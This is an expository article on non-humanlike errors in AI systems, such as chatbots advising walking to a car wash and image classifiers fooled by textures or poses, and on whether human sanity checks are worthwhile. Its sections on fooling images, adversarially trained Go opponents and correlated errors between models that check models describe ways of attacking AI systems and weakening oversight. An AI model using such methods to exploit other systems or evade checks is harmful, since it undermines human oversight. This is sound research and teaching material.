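# Non-humanlike errors in AI systems and the case for human sanity checks

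## The question and the argument for human sanity checks

An AI decision aid is a program that takes in the facts of a case (an X-ray, a loan application, a typed question) and returns an answer or score that somebody acts on. On some tasks, these programs are right more often than the people who used to do the work alone. But they occasionally make mistakes that look absurd to almost anyone. People disagree about whether such mistakes justify keeping a human reviewer who is less accurate than the program overall.

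In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. A few months later, a software engineer in Sri Lanka named Anuradha Weeraman told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. He asked whether he should walk or drive, and they told him to walk, The Indian Express reported.

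A close variant of the question replaces the repair shop with a car wash. *BrainBench* (2026), which presents a commonsense reasoning test, reports that Opper AI put this variant to 53 models and most of them recommended walking. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times and got the wrong answer every time. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked before the question raised the score to 30 per cent, and adding an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn raised it to 85 per cent. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that with the newer Sonnet 4.6, an instruction of this type gave 100 correct answers in 100 trials when used alone, but none or six out of twenty when included in a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products.

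In all 100 successful trials, the model's answer mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, so the model did not lack the relevant fact. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the failure to "salience bias", in which the distance stated in the question outweighs the unstated requirement. One answer it quotes gives a numbered list of reasons for walking and makes an exception only for people who have trouble walking.

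The car wash answer is a *gross error*, one that a competent person can spot without redoing the work. A *subtle error* looks plausible, and people find it only by redoing the work or checking the sources. The car wash answer is also a *non-humanlike error*, an error on a case that competent people rarely get wrong.

### How a system arrives at an answer and a confidence

A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* compares these layers to the floors of a tall building. The pixels of an image enter at the bottom, each layer performs mathematical operations on the output of the layer below, and the top layer produces the result, usually a number for each class. A threshold then turns these numbers into a decision.

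A Danish study of chest X-rays from 1,961 patients, which RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes, shows the mechanism. The commercial tool in the study computed 85 separate predictions, one for each kind of abnormal finding. Its vendor put them on a common scale and took the highest as an overall score between 0 and 1 for "remarkableness". Where to draw the line is then a human choice. With a low threshold the tool flags nearly every abnormal film (it has high sensitivity) but clears few of the normal ones. At a sensitivity of 99.9 per cent it correctly cleared 24.5 per cent of the unremarkable films, and at 98 per cent it cleared 52.7 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*

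A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should receive a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. During training, a separate program compares these probabilities with the word that follows in the text and adjusts the model's internal weights to make that word more probable next time. Developers then train the model further on conversations and on human workers' choices between competing answers. The model answers a user's question by repeatedly predicting the next word.

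Reasoning models go through a further stage of training, in which developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math and code puzzles, and reinforce whatever led to a correct answer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, observed that models trained this way begin to break problems into intermediate calculations (quoted in Willison, 2025). A reasoning model writes out these calculations before it answers.

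"Confidence" has several meanings. For a classifier, it normally means the score. For a language model, it can mean the probability of the words, a rating that the user asks for, or the assured tone of the text, and these may disagree. A score of 0.95 means a 95 per cent chance of being right only if somebody has verified that about 95 in 100 answers with that score are right.

The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases in which every diagnosis came with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model and came close to the radiologists. When confidence was included, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points,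 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose a radiologist and a program each read the same 1,000 films, and the radiologist gets 60 wrong and the program 50. The program is more accurate, but the totals don't show which films it got wrong. They could be the 50 hardest films, or they could be 40 hard films and ten that a medical student would read correctly. A quick human check could catch errors only in the second case, on those ten easy films.

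The Danish researchers compared the tool's misses with the radiologists'. The radiologists' original reports had missed 158 abnormal films, and the researchers set the tool's threshold so that it missed the same number. A thoracic radiologist then graded the misses without knowing which reader had made them, and the tool's were more serious on average. Louis Lind Plesner, who led the study, thought this was probably because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation when they read a film and the tool does not. The tool matched the radiologists on critical misses only when it ran at a higher sensitivity. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* gives a critical miss rate of just over 1 per cent at 95.4 per cent sensitivity. The more serious misses were not necessarily absurd, since one of the tumours that the tool missed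 at a laxer setting looked like a pleural plaque, a benign thickening of the lining of the lung. The study shows that a tool can miss as many films as radiologists do and still make more serious mistakes, but it does not show that those mistakes were non-humanlike.

Average accuracy also describes only the cases on which it was measured. The Yale Review describes a network, reported in a 2018 paper, that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to output "malignant" if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training images. This association would probably produce false alarms in a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler. Such a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on is called a *distribution shift*, and the accuracy figure from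 the original test does not reveal it.

### The case against review

There is a simple argument against letting the weaker judge overrule the stronger, and it holds however odd the stronger judge's mistakes may be. Let the system be right in a share *a* of all cases and the reviewer in a smaller share *h*. Let *s* be the share in which only the system is right, and *r* the share in which only the reviewer is right. The cases that both get right cancel out, so

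*a* − *h* = *s* − *r*.

Since *a* is larger than *h*, *s* must be larger than *r*. A reviewer who imposes their own answer at every disagreement loses *s* correct answers and gains *r*, so accuracy drops from *a* to *h*. Each of the *s* correct answers lost is a *wrong override*. If the system is 95 per cent accurate and the reviewer is 90 per cent accurate, this kind of review causes a net loss of five correct answers in every hundred.

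Seventy years of research suggest that *a* does tend to exceed *h*, even when the system is a simple formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case informally, with statistical or "actuarial" prediction, in which an equation weighs them. Statistical prediction did well in the few studies that existed then, and in later ones. In a later preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that at most 5 per cent of 136 studies favoured the clinician. He was referring to a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), which found mechanical methods about 10 per cent more accurate on average and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical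 Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports a smaller advantage in the same direction.

According to *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), a 1989 review article by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl found that clinicians failed to beat the actuarial method even when they had information the formula lacked. The extra information often did nothing to narrow the gap. This evidence suggests that a reviewer who feels sure of having spotted something the machine missed should usually not be trusted.

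This research is substantial, but it does not settle whether AI systems need human sanity checks. By Grove and colleagues' figures, experts and formulas nearly tied in roughly half the studies. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism* adds that the research seldom examined probabilistic risk assessments, as opposed to yes-or-no predictions of whether a patient is ill. More important, the typical study compares the expert with the formula over a whole set of cases, and does not test what happens when the formula decides and the expert steps in only where its output looks crazy. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the relevant question is often whether human judgement can improve on the best algorithm available, regardless of which is better on average. The formulas in these studies also differ from chatbots. An equation with a handful of inputs can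 be crude or out of date, but the range of mistakes it can make is narrower than a chatbot's.

### Mistakes of a different kind

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) argue that language models' errors do not follow the patterns that safeguards against human error rely on. Casinos rotate their dealers, and surgical teams mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments after it. These safeguards work because human mistakes are patterned. People err at the edge of what they know and err more when tired. One mistake in calculus usually comes with others, and a person who is bad at calculus will often admit it. According to Schneier and Sanders, a language model's errors are scattered over all subjects, so it might just as easily propose that cabbages eat goats as get a calculus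 problem wrong, and it states its errors as confidently as its correct answers.

The essay argues from examples and offers no measurements, and its description of AI errors as random looks overstated. The car wash failure came up in twenty trials out of twenty and in most of the 53 models. It does fit Schneier and Sanders's description in one respect, since nobody would have predicted it from the system's other abilities. They also concede that some of the strangeness is familiar, since a small change of wording can reverse a model's answer, and pollsters know it can do the same to people's answers.

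Karpathy had named the pattern six months earlier. In *Jagged Intelligence*, posted on X on 25 July 2024, he remarked that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems yet get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger, or how many times the letter "r" occurs in "barrier". In people, he wrote, abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced the wording. Three minutes after Karpathy's post, Ethan Mollick replied that he and his co-authors had written of a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper on an experiment with consultants, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. The *jagged frontier* is the uneven boundary between tasks that an AI does well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it does badly.

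People are also better at some tasks than others, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as jagged only to the extent that its peaks and valleys differ from those of a human population. The paper expresses the model's score on each task as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and uses the spread of these numbers as an index of jaggedness. The index compares whole tasks, but the argument for human review depends on individual cases. A model could stand equally far above people on every task, and so score zero on the index, yet still fail on individual cases that any child would get right.

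### The argument in six premises

The argument defends a narrow form of human review called a *sanity check*, in which a person looks only for gross errors and leaves every other output alone. In a *full review*, the person judges each case independently and may replace the system's answer with their own. Research on clinical prediction counts against full review.

1. AI systems, including ones that are more accurate than people on average, make gross errors that competent people would not make.
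2. Such errors will persist as the systems improve.
3. A person who is less accurate overall can be justified in overruling the system on such errors.
4. Human reviewers do in fact catch them.
5. What the reviewers catch outweighs their wrong overrides and the cost of the review.
6. No cheaper check catches the same errors.

Conclusion: such systems should have a human sanity check, even where the human is the less accurate judge.

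All six premises have to hold, at least for the particular system and task in question. An error that appears only in a researcher's puzzle gives little support to the fifth premise, and an error that reviewers approve gives no support to the fourth.

### Ways of rejecting it

One could argue that the first premise is false because the absurd cases are curiosities. They are trick questions, or somebody searched for inputs that make the system fail, and people fall for tricks too. On this view, a fair comparison would find few gross errors in ordinary use that only machines make.

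A more common response accepts that the errors exist but expects them to go away. This denies the second premise, and experts disagree about it. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that the failures were "not fundamental issues" and that better training would fix them, though he advised users to keep a human in the loop for now. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the opposite view in autumn 2025, saying in remarks quoted by The Yale Review that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and calling the problem "very fundamental". Morris and colleagues give a worked example in which Gemini 3 Pro is smoother than its predecessor, with the index down from 1.50 to 0.91, but it uses only two tasks and they offer it as an illustration of the method. If the optimists are right, the argument still holds until the errors are fixed.

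Those who follow Meehl will deny the third premise. They can grant that the machine sometimes makes ridiculous errors and still maintain that a reviewer allowed to overrule it will do so too often. But the equation above covers all disagreements taken together, so the reviewer could still be nearly always right within some recognisable subset. Meehl himself allowed for one such exception, the case of the broken leg.

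Doubts about the fourth premise concern how reviewers perform in practice, at the end of a shift, after hundreds of correct outputs and with no particular reason to suspect the next one. People who reject the fifth premise accept that reviewers catch some gross errors, but think these errors are too rare, or too cheap to fix later, to justify the reviewers' time and the correct answers that reviewers wrongly change.

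That leaves the sixth premise, which engineers could dispute. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the replies. A system can also pass on the cases it is unsure of, which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best in the radiology test, or the operator can have a second model check the first. The car wash results give some reason for caution about all three methods. Plain repetition would not have helped Jo, who got the same wrong answer every time, and a second model picked at random from Opper AI's 53 would more likely than not have agreed with the first that the owner should leave the car at home.

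## What makes an error non-humanlike, and how to measure it

Whether an error is non-humanlike depends on which competent people we use as the comparison, what conditions they work under, and how rarely they must get the same case wrong for the error to count. An X-ray that is easy for a radiologist may be hard for an accountant, and even the radiologist would do badly with only a fifth of a second per film.

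Experiments on people differ widely in their conditions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used data from people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 categories. The hundred adults in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) each answered six riddles in a quiet room, with no time limit, and wrote down their reasoning. A wrong answer in the first experiment may only mean that the person blinked, which is much less likely in the second. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any differences from the model's test.

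The threshold is a matter of choice. One reasonable rule is that at least 95 per cent of the stated group would get the case right. Ten people are too few to show this. Even if all ten answer correctly, the error rate in the wider group could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

### "No human would do this"

People often say that no human would make a particular AI error, and a survey can test that claim. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 10,000 people answered the car wash question by choosing between "drive" and "walk" with no added context, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". More than a quarter gave the absurd answer, so the models' error was humanlike relative to that group under those conditions. It may still be non-humanlike relative to people with time and a reason to think, such as a driver looking at their own dirty car, but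 the survey did not test them. *BrainBench* has no formal human baseline for its 100 questions, although they are meant to be trivially easy for people.

A low human average on a test with many items is harder to interpret. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people averaged 71 per cent on questions about everyday cause and effect. That average could include some questions that everybody gets right, and a model that failed those would be making non-humanlike errors, so people and models have to be compared question by question. The 46 language models tested tended to fail the questions that people also found hard, which mostly counts against the claim that their errors are non-humanlike. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) also reports that larger models rank difficult sentence structures in an order closer to the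 human one. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), people solved only 59.9 per cent of the grid puzzles on a single attempt, so a model's failure on one of them is not by itself evidence of a non-humanlike error.

Some experiments pick out the cases on which people agree. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) separately analysed the stimuli that every participant had put in the same one of two categories. Four vision models agreed with the participants on 45.3 to 54.5 per cent of these, about what guessing would produce. Unanimous participants can be wrong, but their agreement is a better starting point than an author's guess about what people find easy.

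### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The typical absurd AI error is rare, confident, grossly wrong and not shared by people. An error can have any one of these properties without the other three, but popular accounts such as Schneier and Sanders's conflate several of them.

A rare error may be neither confident nor gross, and people may make it too. Suppose an X-ray program overlooks one faint tumour in 5,000 films. It gives that film a middling score, and most radiologists misread the same film.

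A confident error can still be humanlike. For example, a model may confidently make the same mistake as most people on a question about cause and effect, and that error is also common and plausible. Confidence is also a poor guide to where a model will fail. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring in each problem, and separately asked them to rate the problems' difficulty. The red herrings hurt performance most on the problems the models had rated as easy.

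*Gross.* In January, many people write the previous year on forms. If a program did the same and flagged the field for checking, its error would be gross, but also common, unconfident and shared by people. Some gross human errors are far more serious. For example, surgeons have operated on the wrong part of the body, which others can recognize as an error without repeating the operation.

Some errors are non-humanlike because people do not share them. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92 per cent of the time, though people found them easily and the words were clearly in the models' vocabulary. These errors are common but subtle, because nobody notices a missing word until they look for it, and an omission comes with no statement of confidence.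 Counting errors can be similar, since a wrong count looks much like a right one. The 23 language models in *Artificial Effort* (2026) averaged 100 per cent on addition but 27.2 per cent on counting zeros.

The four properties affect the argument for sanity checks in different ways. A sanity check can catch only gross errors, whether or not people also make them. If people do not share an error, a reviewer is more likely to know the right answer. If the system is confident, it will not refer the case to a reviewer on its own, and if the error is rare, the reviewer has to look at many good outputs to find it.

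Hallucination and statistical bias often come up in the same discussions, but neither means the same thing as a non-humanlike error. A *hallucination* is content that a language model makes up and presents as fact, such as a court case that never took place. An invented case with a believable name is usually a subtle error. The advice to walk to the car wash is not a hallucination, because it contains nothing made up. *Statistical bias* is an average error in one direction. A program that values every house 3 per cent too high is biased, though no single valuation looks odd. A program can also make absurd valuations without being biased, if the ones that are too high and the ones that are too low cancel out.

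### Error consistency

Two judges who are both usually right will agree on most cases even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. At 95 per cent accuracy each, independent judges agree 90.5 per cent of the time, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. Geirhos and colleagues corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's answers to a questionnaire. They applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong, and called the result *error consistency*:

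kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The judges agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Observed agreement is the share of cases on which they agree. Expected agreement is the share on which independent judges with the same accuracies would agree, on average. For accuracies *p* and *q*, it is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If a machine and a person judge the same 1,000 cases and each gets 900 right, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 900 cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. They disagree on the other 100 cases, and because they are equally accurate, each is right on half of those. Each therefore makes 100 errors, 50 of which they share.

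| Kappa | Observed agreement | Both right | Only the machine right | Only the person right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 0.90 | 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When kappa is 0, the person and the machine share only ten errors, and the person alone would be right on 90 of the machine's 100. If the two are equally accurate, the person is right on a share *h*(1 − kappa) of the machine's errors, where *h* is the person's accuracy. A low kappa therefore means that the person could in principle correct many of them. That alone does not justify overruling the machine, because when the two are equally accurate, always siding with the person would add as many errors as it removed.

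*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to interpret kappa. Suppose one judge copies the other's result on some share of the cases and is right or wrong independently, at the same rate, on the rest. Kappa then equals the share copied, which is 44 per cent in the example.

This reading works only when the two judges are equally accurate. Suppose a system is 95 per cent accurate, and a reviewer who is 90 per cent accurate also gets every one of the system's errors wrong, so they can correct none of them. Agreement is 0.95 and expected agreement is 0.86, but kappa is only 0.64. Kappa is zero whenever exactly one judge is perfect, and undefined when both are. Kappa estimates are also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 cases the 95 per cent confidence interval spans about 0.2, and the problem is worst when a judge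 is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Highly accurate systems are therefore harder to study this way, because they make few errors to compare.

Kappa between a machine and a person should also be compared with kappa between people, who do not all fail on the same cases. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, the values for 45 pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, with a mean of 0.489. A kappa of 0.3 between a machine and one person is within this range, so the values of 0.15 to 0.45 that *LAION-C* (2025) reports for vision models mean little without a human–human figure for the same images. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people and found that no model came close to the human level.

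A low kappa can come from unusual successes as well as unusual failures. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test with Dutch word puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 items on which all three human judgements were wrong. Each such success lowers the model's agreement with people but gives a reviewer nothing to fix.

### What kappa leaves out

Kappa records only whether an answer is right or wrong, so calling a car a truck counts the same as calling it a dog, as Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues point out in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021). They compared two image classifiers, a vision transformer and a convolutional network. The transformer was more like people by kappa, but the convolutional network was more like people in which categories it confused with which others.

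*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu and Bikakis, 2024) proposed a companion measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two judges who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. The two measures can give different results even among people. Xu and colleagues found that, on images with severely reduced contrast, participants largely failed on the same pictures but rarely chose the same wrong label. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related measure of how far two language models' mistakes overlap beyond chance, to study models that check other models.

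Like kappa, the definition of a non-humanlike error depends on which cases are answered wrongly, so it misses differences in the wrong answers themselves. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) had models and people repeat strings of digits. In a set-up meant to imitate human forgetting, 87 per cent of the models' wrong answers had the right length, against 55 per cent of people's. A model would often return the whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people seldom do. People also fail on long strings, so these are not errors on easy cases, but the models' wrong answers are unlike human ones and harder to spot.

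None of these measures accounts for how severe an error is. Someone has to judge severity separately, as a radiologist did in the Danish X-ray study.

### A worst-case definition

Kappa averages over a set of cases, whereas *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) considers whether there is any situation in which an ordinary person would do better. It defines a system as *human-robust* in a given environment if an all-knowing observer could find no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over the decisions without the benefit of hindsight, would "consistently and intentionally" get a substantially better outcome.

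The term "ordinary skill" comes from patent law and keeps the standard from depending on what a genius could do, though one can also define it for amateurs or professionals. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses. "Intentionally" excludes people who do the right thing for a bad reason, like beginners at the board game Go who rush to capture stones that are already lost and happen to remove a danger. What counts as substantially better depends on the task, and in Go it means winning rather than losing.

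The researchers tested Go programs that play far better than people on average, using opponents trained to find their weaknesses. The programs did not meet even the weakest version of this standard. In the positions these opponents brought about, an amateur could find the right defence "virtually 100% of the time".

This is good evidence that a system much stronger than people can make gross, non-humanlike errors. It is much weaker evidence that human review would work, because the all-knowing observer already knows when to step in, and noticing that is the hardest part of a real reviewer's job. The definition also depends on the environment, which in the Go experiments included these specially trained opponents, so a program can fail the standard and still almost never blunder like this against ordinary players.

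### Failure rates on tests and in use

The same caution applies to tests made of hand-picked questions. One wrong answer is enough to show that an error exists. How often it occurs in use depends on how often such questions come up. If trick questions make up a share *t* of what users ask, and a model fails a share *f* of those and a share *g* of everything else, its overall failure rate is

*tf* + (1 − *t*)*g*.

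A test of trick questions measures only *f*. If a model fails 40 per cent of these questions and they make up one in 10,000 requests, they account for 40 failures per million requests. The test doesn't measure *g*, which could be zero or large enough to make the trick questions irrelevant.

Even *f* depends on who wrote the questions. In *BrainBench*, all eight models failed the same three questions on every run and answered the same ten correctly. One category contained questions of both kinds, so choosing different questions from that category could have produced a very different score.

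Estimating how often these errors occur in use requires sampling ordinary cases. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) comes closer to this, testing a model on 1,500 claims for repairs that it had not seen in training. A second model graded the answers and gave 81 of them, or 5.4 per cent, a low score. The researchers read those 81 and found that many were acceptable answers in different words or at a different level of detail. The real errors included missing repairs and wrong parts. Because the researchers read only the low-scoring answers, they could have missed errors in answers that the second model had scored higher.

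Ordinary samples can miss rare errors. If a reviewer checked 1,500 randomly chosen claims and found no gross error, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500, at 95 per cent confidence. A company that handled a million claims a year might then be making up to 2,000 gross errors a year despite finding none in its test.

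## Confident misclassification of images people find easy

Researchers have studied non-humanlike errors longest in image recognition, where they can show people and programs the same pictures. Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Since the mid-2010s, some networks have classified ImageNet's own test photographs more accurately than people. Two common designs are the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every patch of a picture, and the vision transformer, which learns which parts to combine.

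### Shortcut learning

Suppose a developer trains a network on equal numbers of cow and camel photographs. In 95 per cent of the cow pictures the animal stands on grass, and in 95 per cent of the camel pictures it stands on sand. Training adjusts the weights to raise the score of the correct class, and it can use any cue that correlates with that class. If grass is easier to detect than the outline of a cow, the network can classify 95 per cent of the pictures correctly from the background alone. The developer then tests it on photographs held back from the same collection. Most of those cows stand on grass too, so the network scores 95 per cent again, and nobody notices a problem until it labels a cow on a beach as a camel.

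This is *shortcut learning*, relying on a cue that goes with the right answer in the training and test images but not everywhere else. The rulers beside malignant skin lesions were one such shortcut. Backgrounds and typical poses can also be shortcuts, but texture is the best-studied example. Tuli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a program can largely solve ImageNet by looking at small patches, so a network can do well on it while learning little about the overall shapes of things.

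To find out whether a network relies on shape or texture, researchers use *cue-conflict images*, such as a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. People mostly answer "cat". Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, gave such images to 24 standard networks and to eight that had learned their features from unlabelled pictures. Most of the eight relied heavily on texture, as standard networks do. Three relied on it less, but still chose the texture in 58 to 61 per cent of the cases where they named either the shape or the texture correctly.

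Making a network rely more on shape does not necessarily make its errors more humanlike. After Tuli and colleagues retrained a convolutional network on rotated, blurred and recoloured photographs, it used shape more often, but its errors matched people's less closely than before.

### Why the confidence score stays high

The top layer of a classifier computes a raw score *z* for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into confidences that add up to 100 per cent:

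confidence in class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose there are only three classes, and the raw scores are 7 for elephant, 2 for cat and 1 for dog. The confidence in "elephant" is then 99.1 per cent. If the raw scores were −3, −8 and −9, perhaps because the picture has little in common with any of the three animals, the confidence would still be 99.1 per cent, since only the differences between the scores matter. Softmax measures how far one class is ahead of the others and has no way to express "none of these".

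Training does not correct this, because every training picture belongs to one of the classes and the procedure rewards high confidence in the right one. Television static never appears in training, so the network is never penalised for high confidence on it. An artificial picture can also contain more of a shortcut than any real photograph. In the first example, if elephant skin fills the whole frame and doubles all three raw scores, the confidence rises to 99.995 per cent.

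People and networks also guess differently when a picture is unreadable. As Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues added increasing noise to photographs, the standard network ResNet-50 ended up calling nearly everything a knife. Three of the networks trained on unlabelled pictures settled on "clock". People spread their errors roughly evenly over the 16 available categories.

### Early demonstrations

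Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for meaningless images that networks would classify with high confidence. They started with random images, kept those to which a network gave the highest confidence for some class, altered them slightly and repeated the process. This produced images that look like static to people but that a network trained on handwritten digits labelled as particular digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. On an ImageNet network, a generator of regular patterns worked better, and the median confidence reached 88 per cent. Some of these patterns contained a trace of the object, such as red lines resembling stitching in the "baseball".

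The researchers then retrained the ImageNet network with fooling images as an additional class, which cut its median confidence for newly bred images to about 12 per cent. Retraining did not work for the digit network, because the researchers could always breed new images that fooled it. The networks make these gross errors with high confidence, but an ordinary user would rarely come across such an image.

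Familiar objects at unfamiliar angles are a more realistic test. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rendered three-dimensional computer models of objects such as school buses and fire engines in random positions. Inception-v3, an ImageNet network that recognised the objects in their usual poses, misclassified about 97 per cent of the possible poses. It labelled a school bus in one of these poses a punching bag. More than 99 per cent of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other ImageNet networks. The 97 per cent figure gives every orientation equal weight, including views that people might also find difficult, so it is not an error rate for traffic. However, a driving system should still be able to recognise a bus lying on its side.

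The third demonstration used unmodified photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected pictures from websites, discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and had people check the rest. A different network, DenseNet-121, classified only about 2 per cent of the resulting 7,500 photographs, called ImageNet-A, correctly. Because the researchers kept only pictures that the ResNet-50 got wrong, this figure does not measure how often networks fail on photographs in general. It does show that the errors are not peculiar to one network, since a second one failed on most of the same pictures.

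ImageNet-A did not stay hard for long. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models from Natural Language Supervision* and reported that it classified 77 per cent of ImageNet-A correctly. OpenAI trained the model on 400 million images paired with text.

### Do networks and people fail on the same images?

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with people image by image, which none of these demonstrations did. They tested 16 convolutional networks and measured error consistency using kappa. On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both about 96 per cent accurate. On 1,280 cue-conflict images, kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people. It was 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012.

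If a person and a network are each 90 per cent accurate, the person will correctly classify about 84 per cent of the images the network gets wrong when kappa is 0.07, but only about 60 per cent when it is 0.33.

The networks agreed closely with one another. On line drawings, kappa reached 0.793 between two networks with quite different designs. Even CORnet-S, which was modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.711 with ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images and only 0.066 with people. Silhouettes were a partial exception, since networks that did better on ImageNet also made errors more like people's on those images. The companion study on self-supervised networks gives a mean of 0.32 between people, but it used the same images, so this is not independent confirmation.

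*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, rotated photographs and pictures with noise or low contrast. By then the best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, beat people by a wide margin overall, but its errors matched theirs poorly. It fits the first premise of the argument for sanity checks, which describes a system that beats people on average and still fails on images that people get right. However, people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so the models' lead might shrink or disappear if people had longer to look.

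According to the study, networks may resemble each other so much because those trained on the same pictures can learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. In line with this, two very different networks trained on the same data agreed more than two identical networks trained on very different data. Efforts to fix one weakness sometimes created another. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50 per cent in five networks that had gone through adversarial training, which exposes a network to images slightly altered to fool it.

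It is hard to compare different distortions, because nobody knows how much blur equals how much noise. Xu and colleagues dealt with this in 2026 by measuring distortions by their effect on people. They converted each human accuracy *a* into ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which spreads out values close to 100 per cent. The difficulty of a distorted set is then

Δ = (mean on distorted images − mean on undistorted images) / *s*,

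where *s* is the standard deviation on the undistorted images. They sorted the distortions into four levels of difficulty and left out the most extreme level, at which people were only guessing.

Among the 31 models tested, CLIP and BLIP, another model trained on captioned pictures, were the most consistently close to people. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers when the distortion was moderate, but less close when it was severe, where their agreement with people approached zero on several distortions. The human answers came from the 2021 study, with four people per condition, so the smaller differences in the ranking may not be reliable. The remaining gap between models and people is better supported, since it appeared for almost every model.

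### Five-legged dogs and fake illusions

CLIP and BLIP match pictures with text. Newer vision-language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions about a picture, and their errors are easier to describe. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things and asked five of these newer models to count. They gave 68 mammals a fifth leg and 23 birds a third leg. They also added a stripe to the Adidas logo, took stars off national flags and removed a piece from the starting position in chess. People checked all the generated pictures and rejected the unclear ones.

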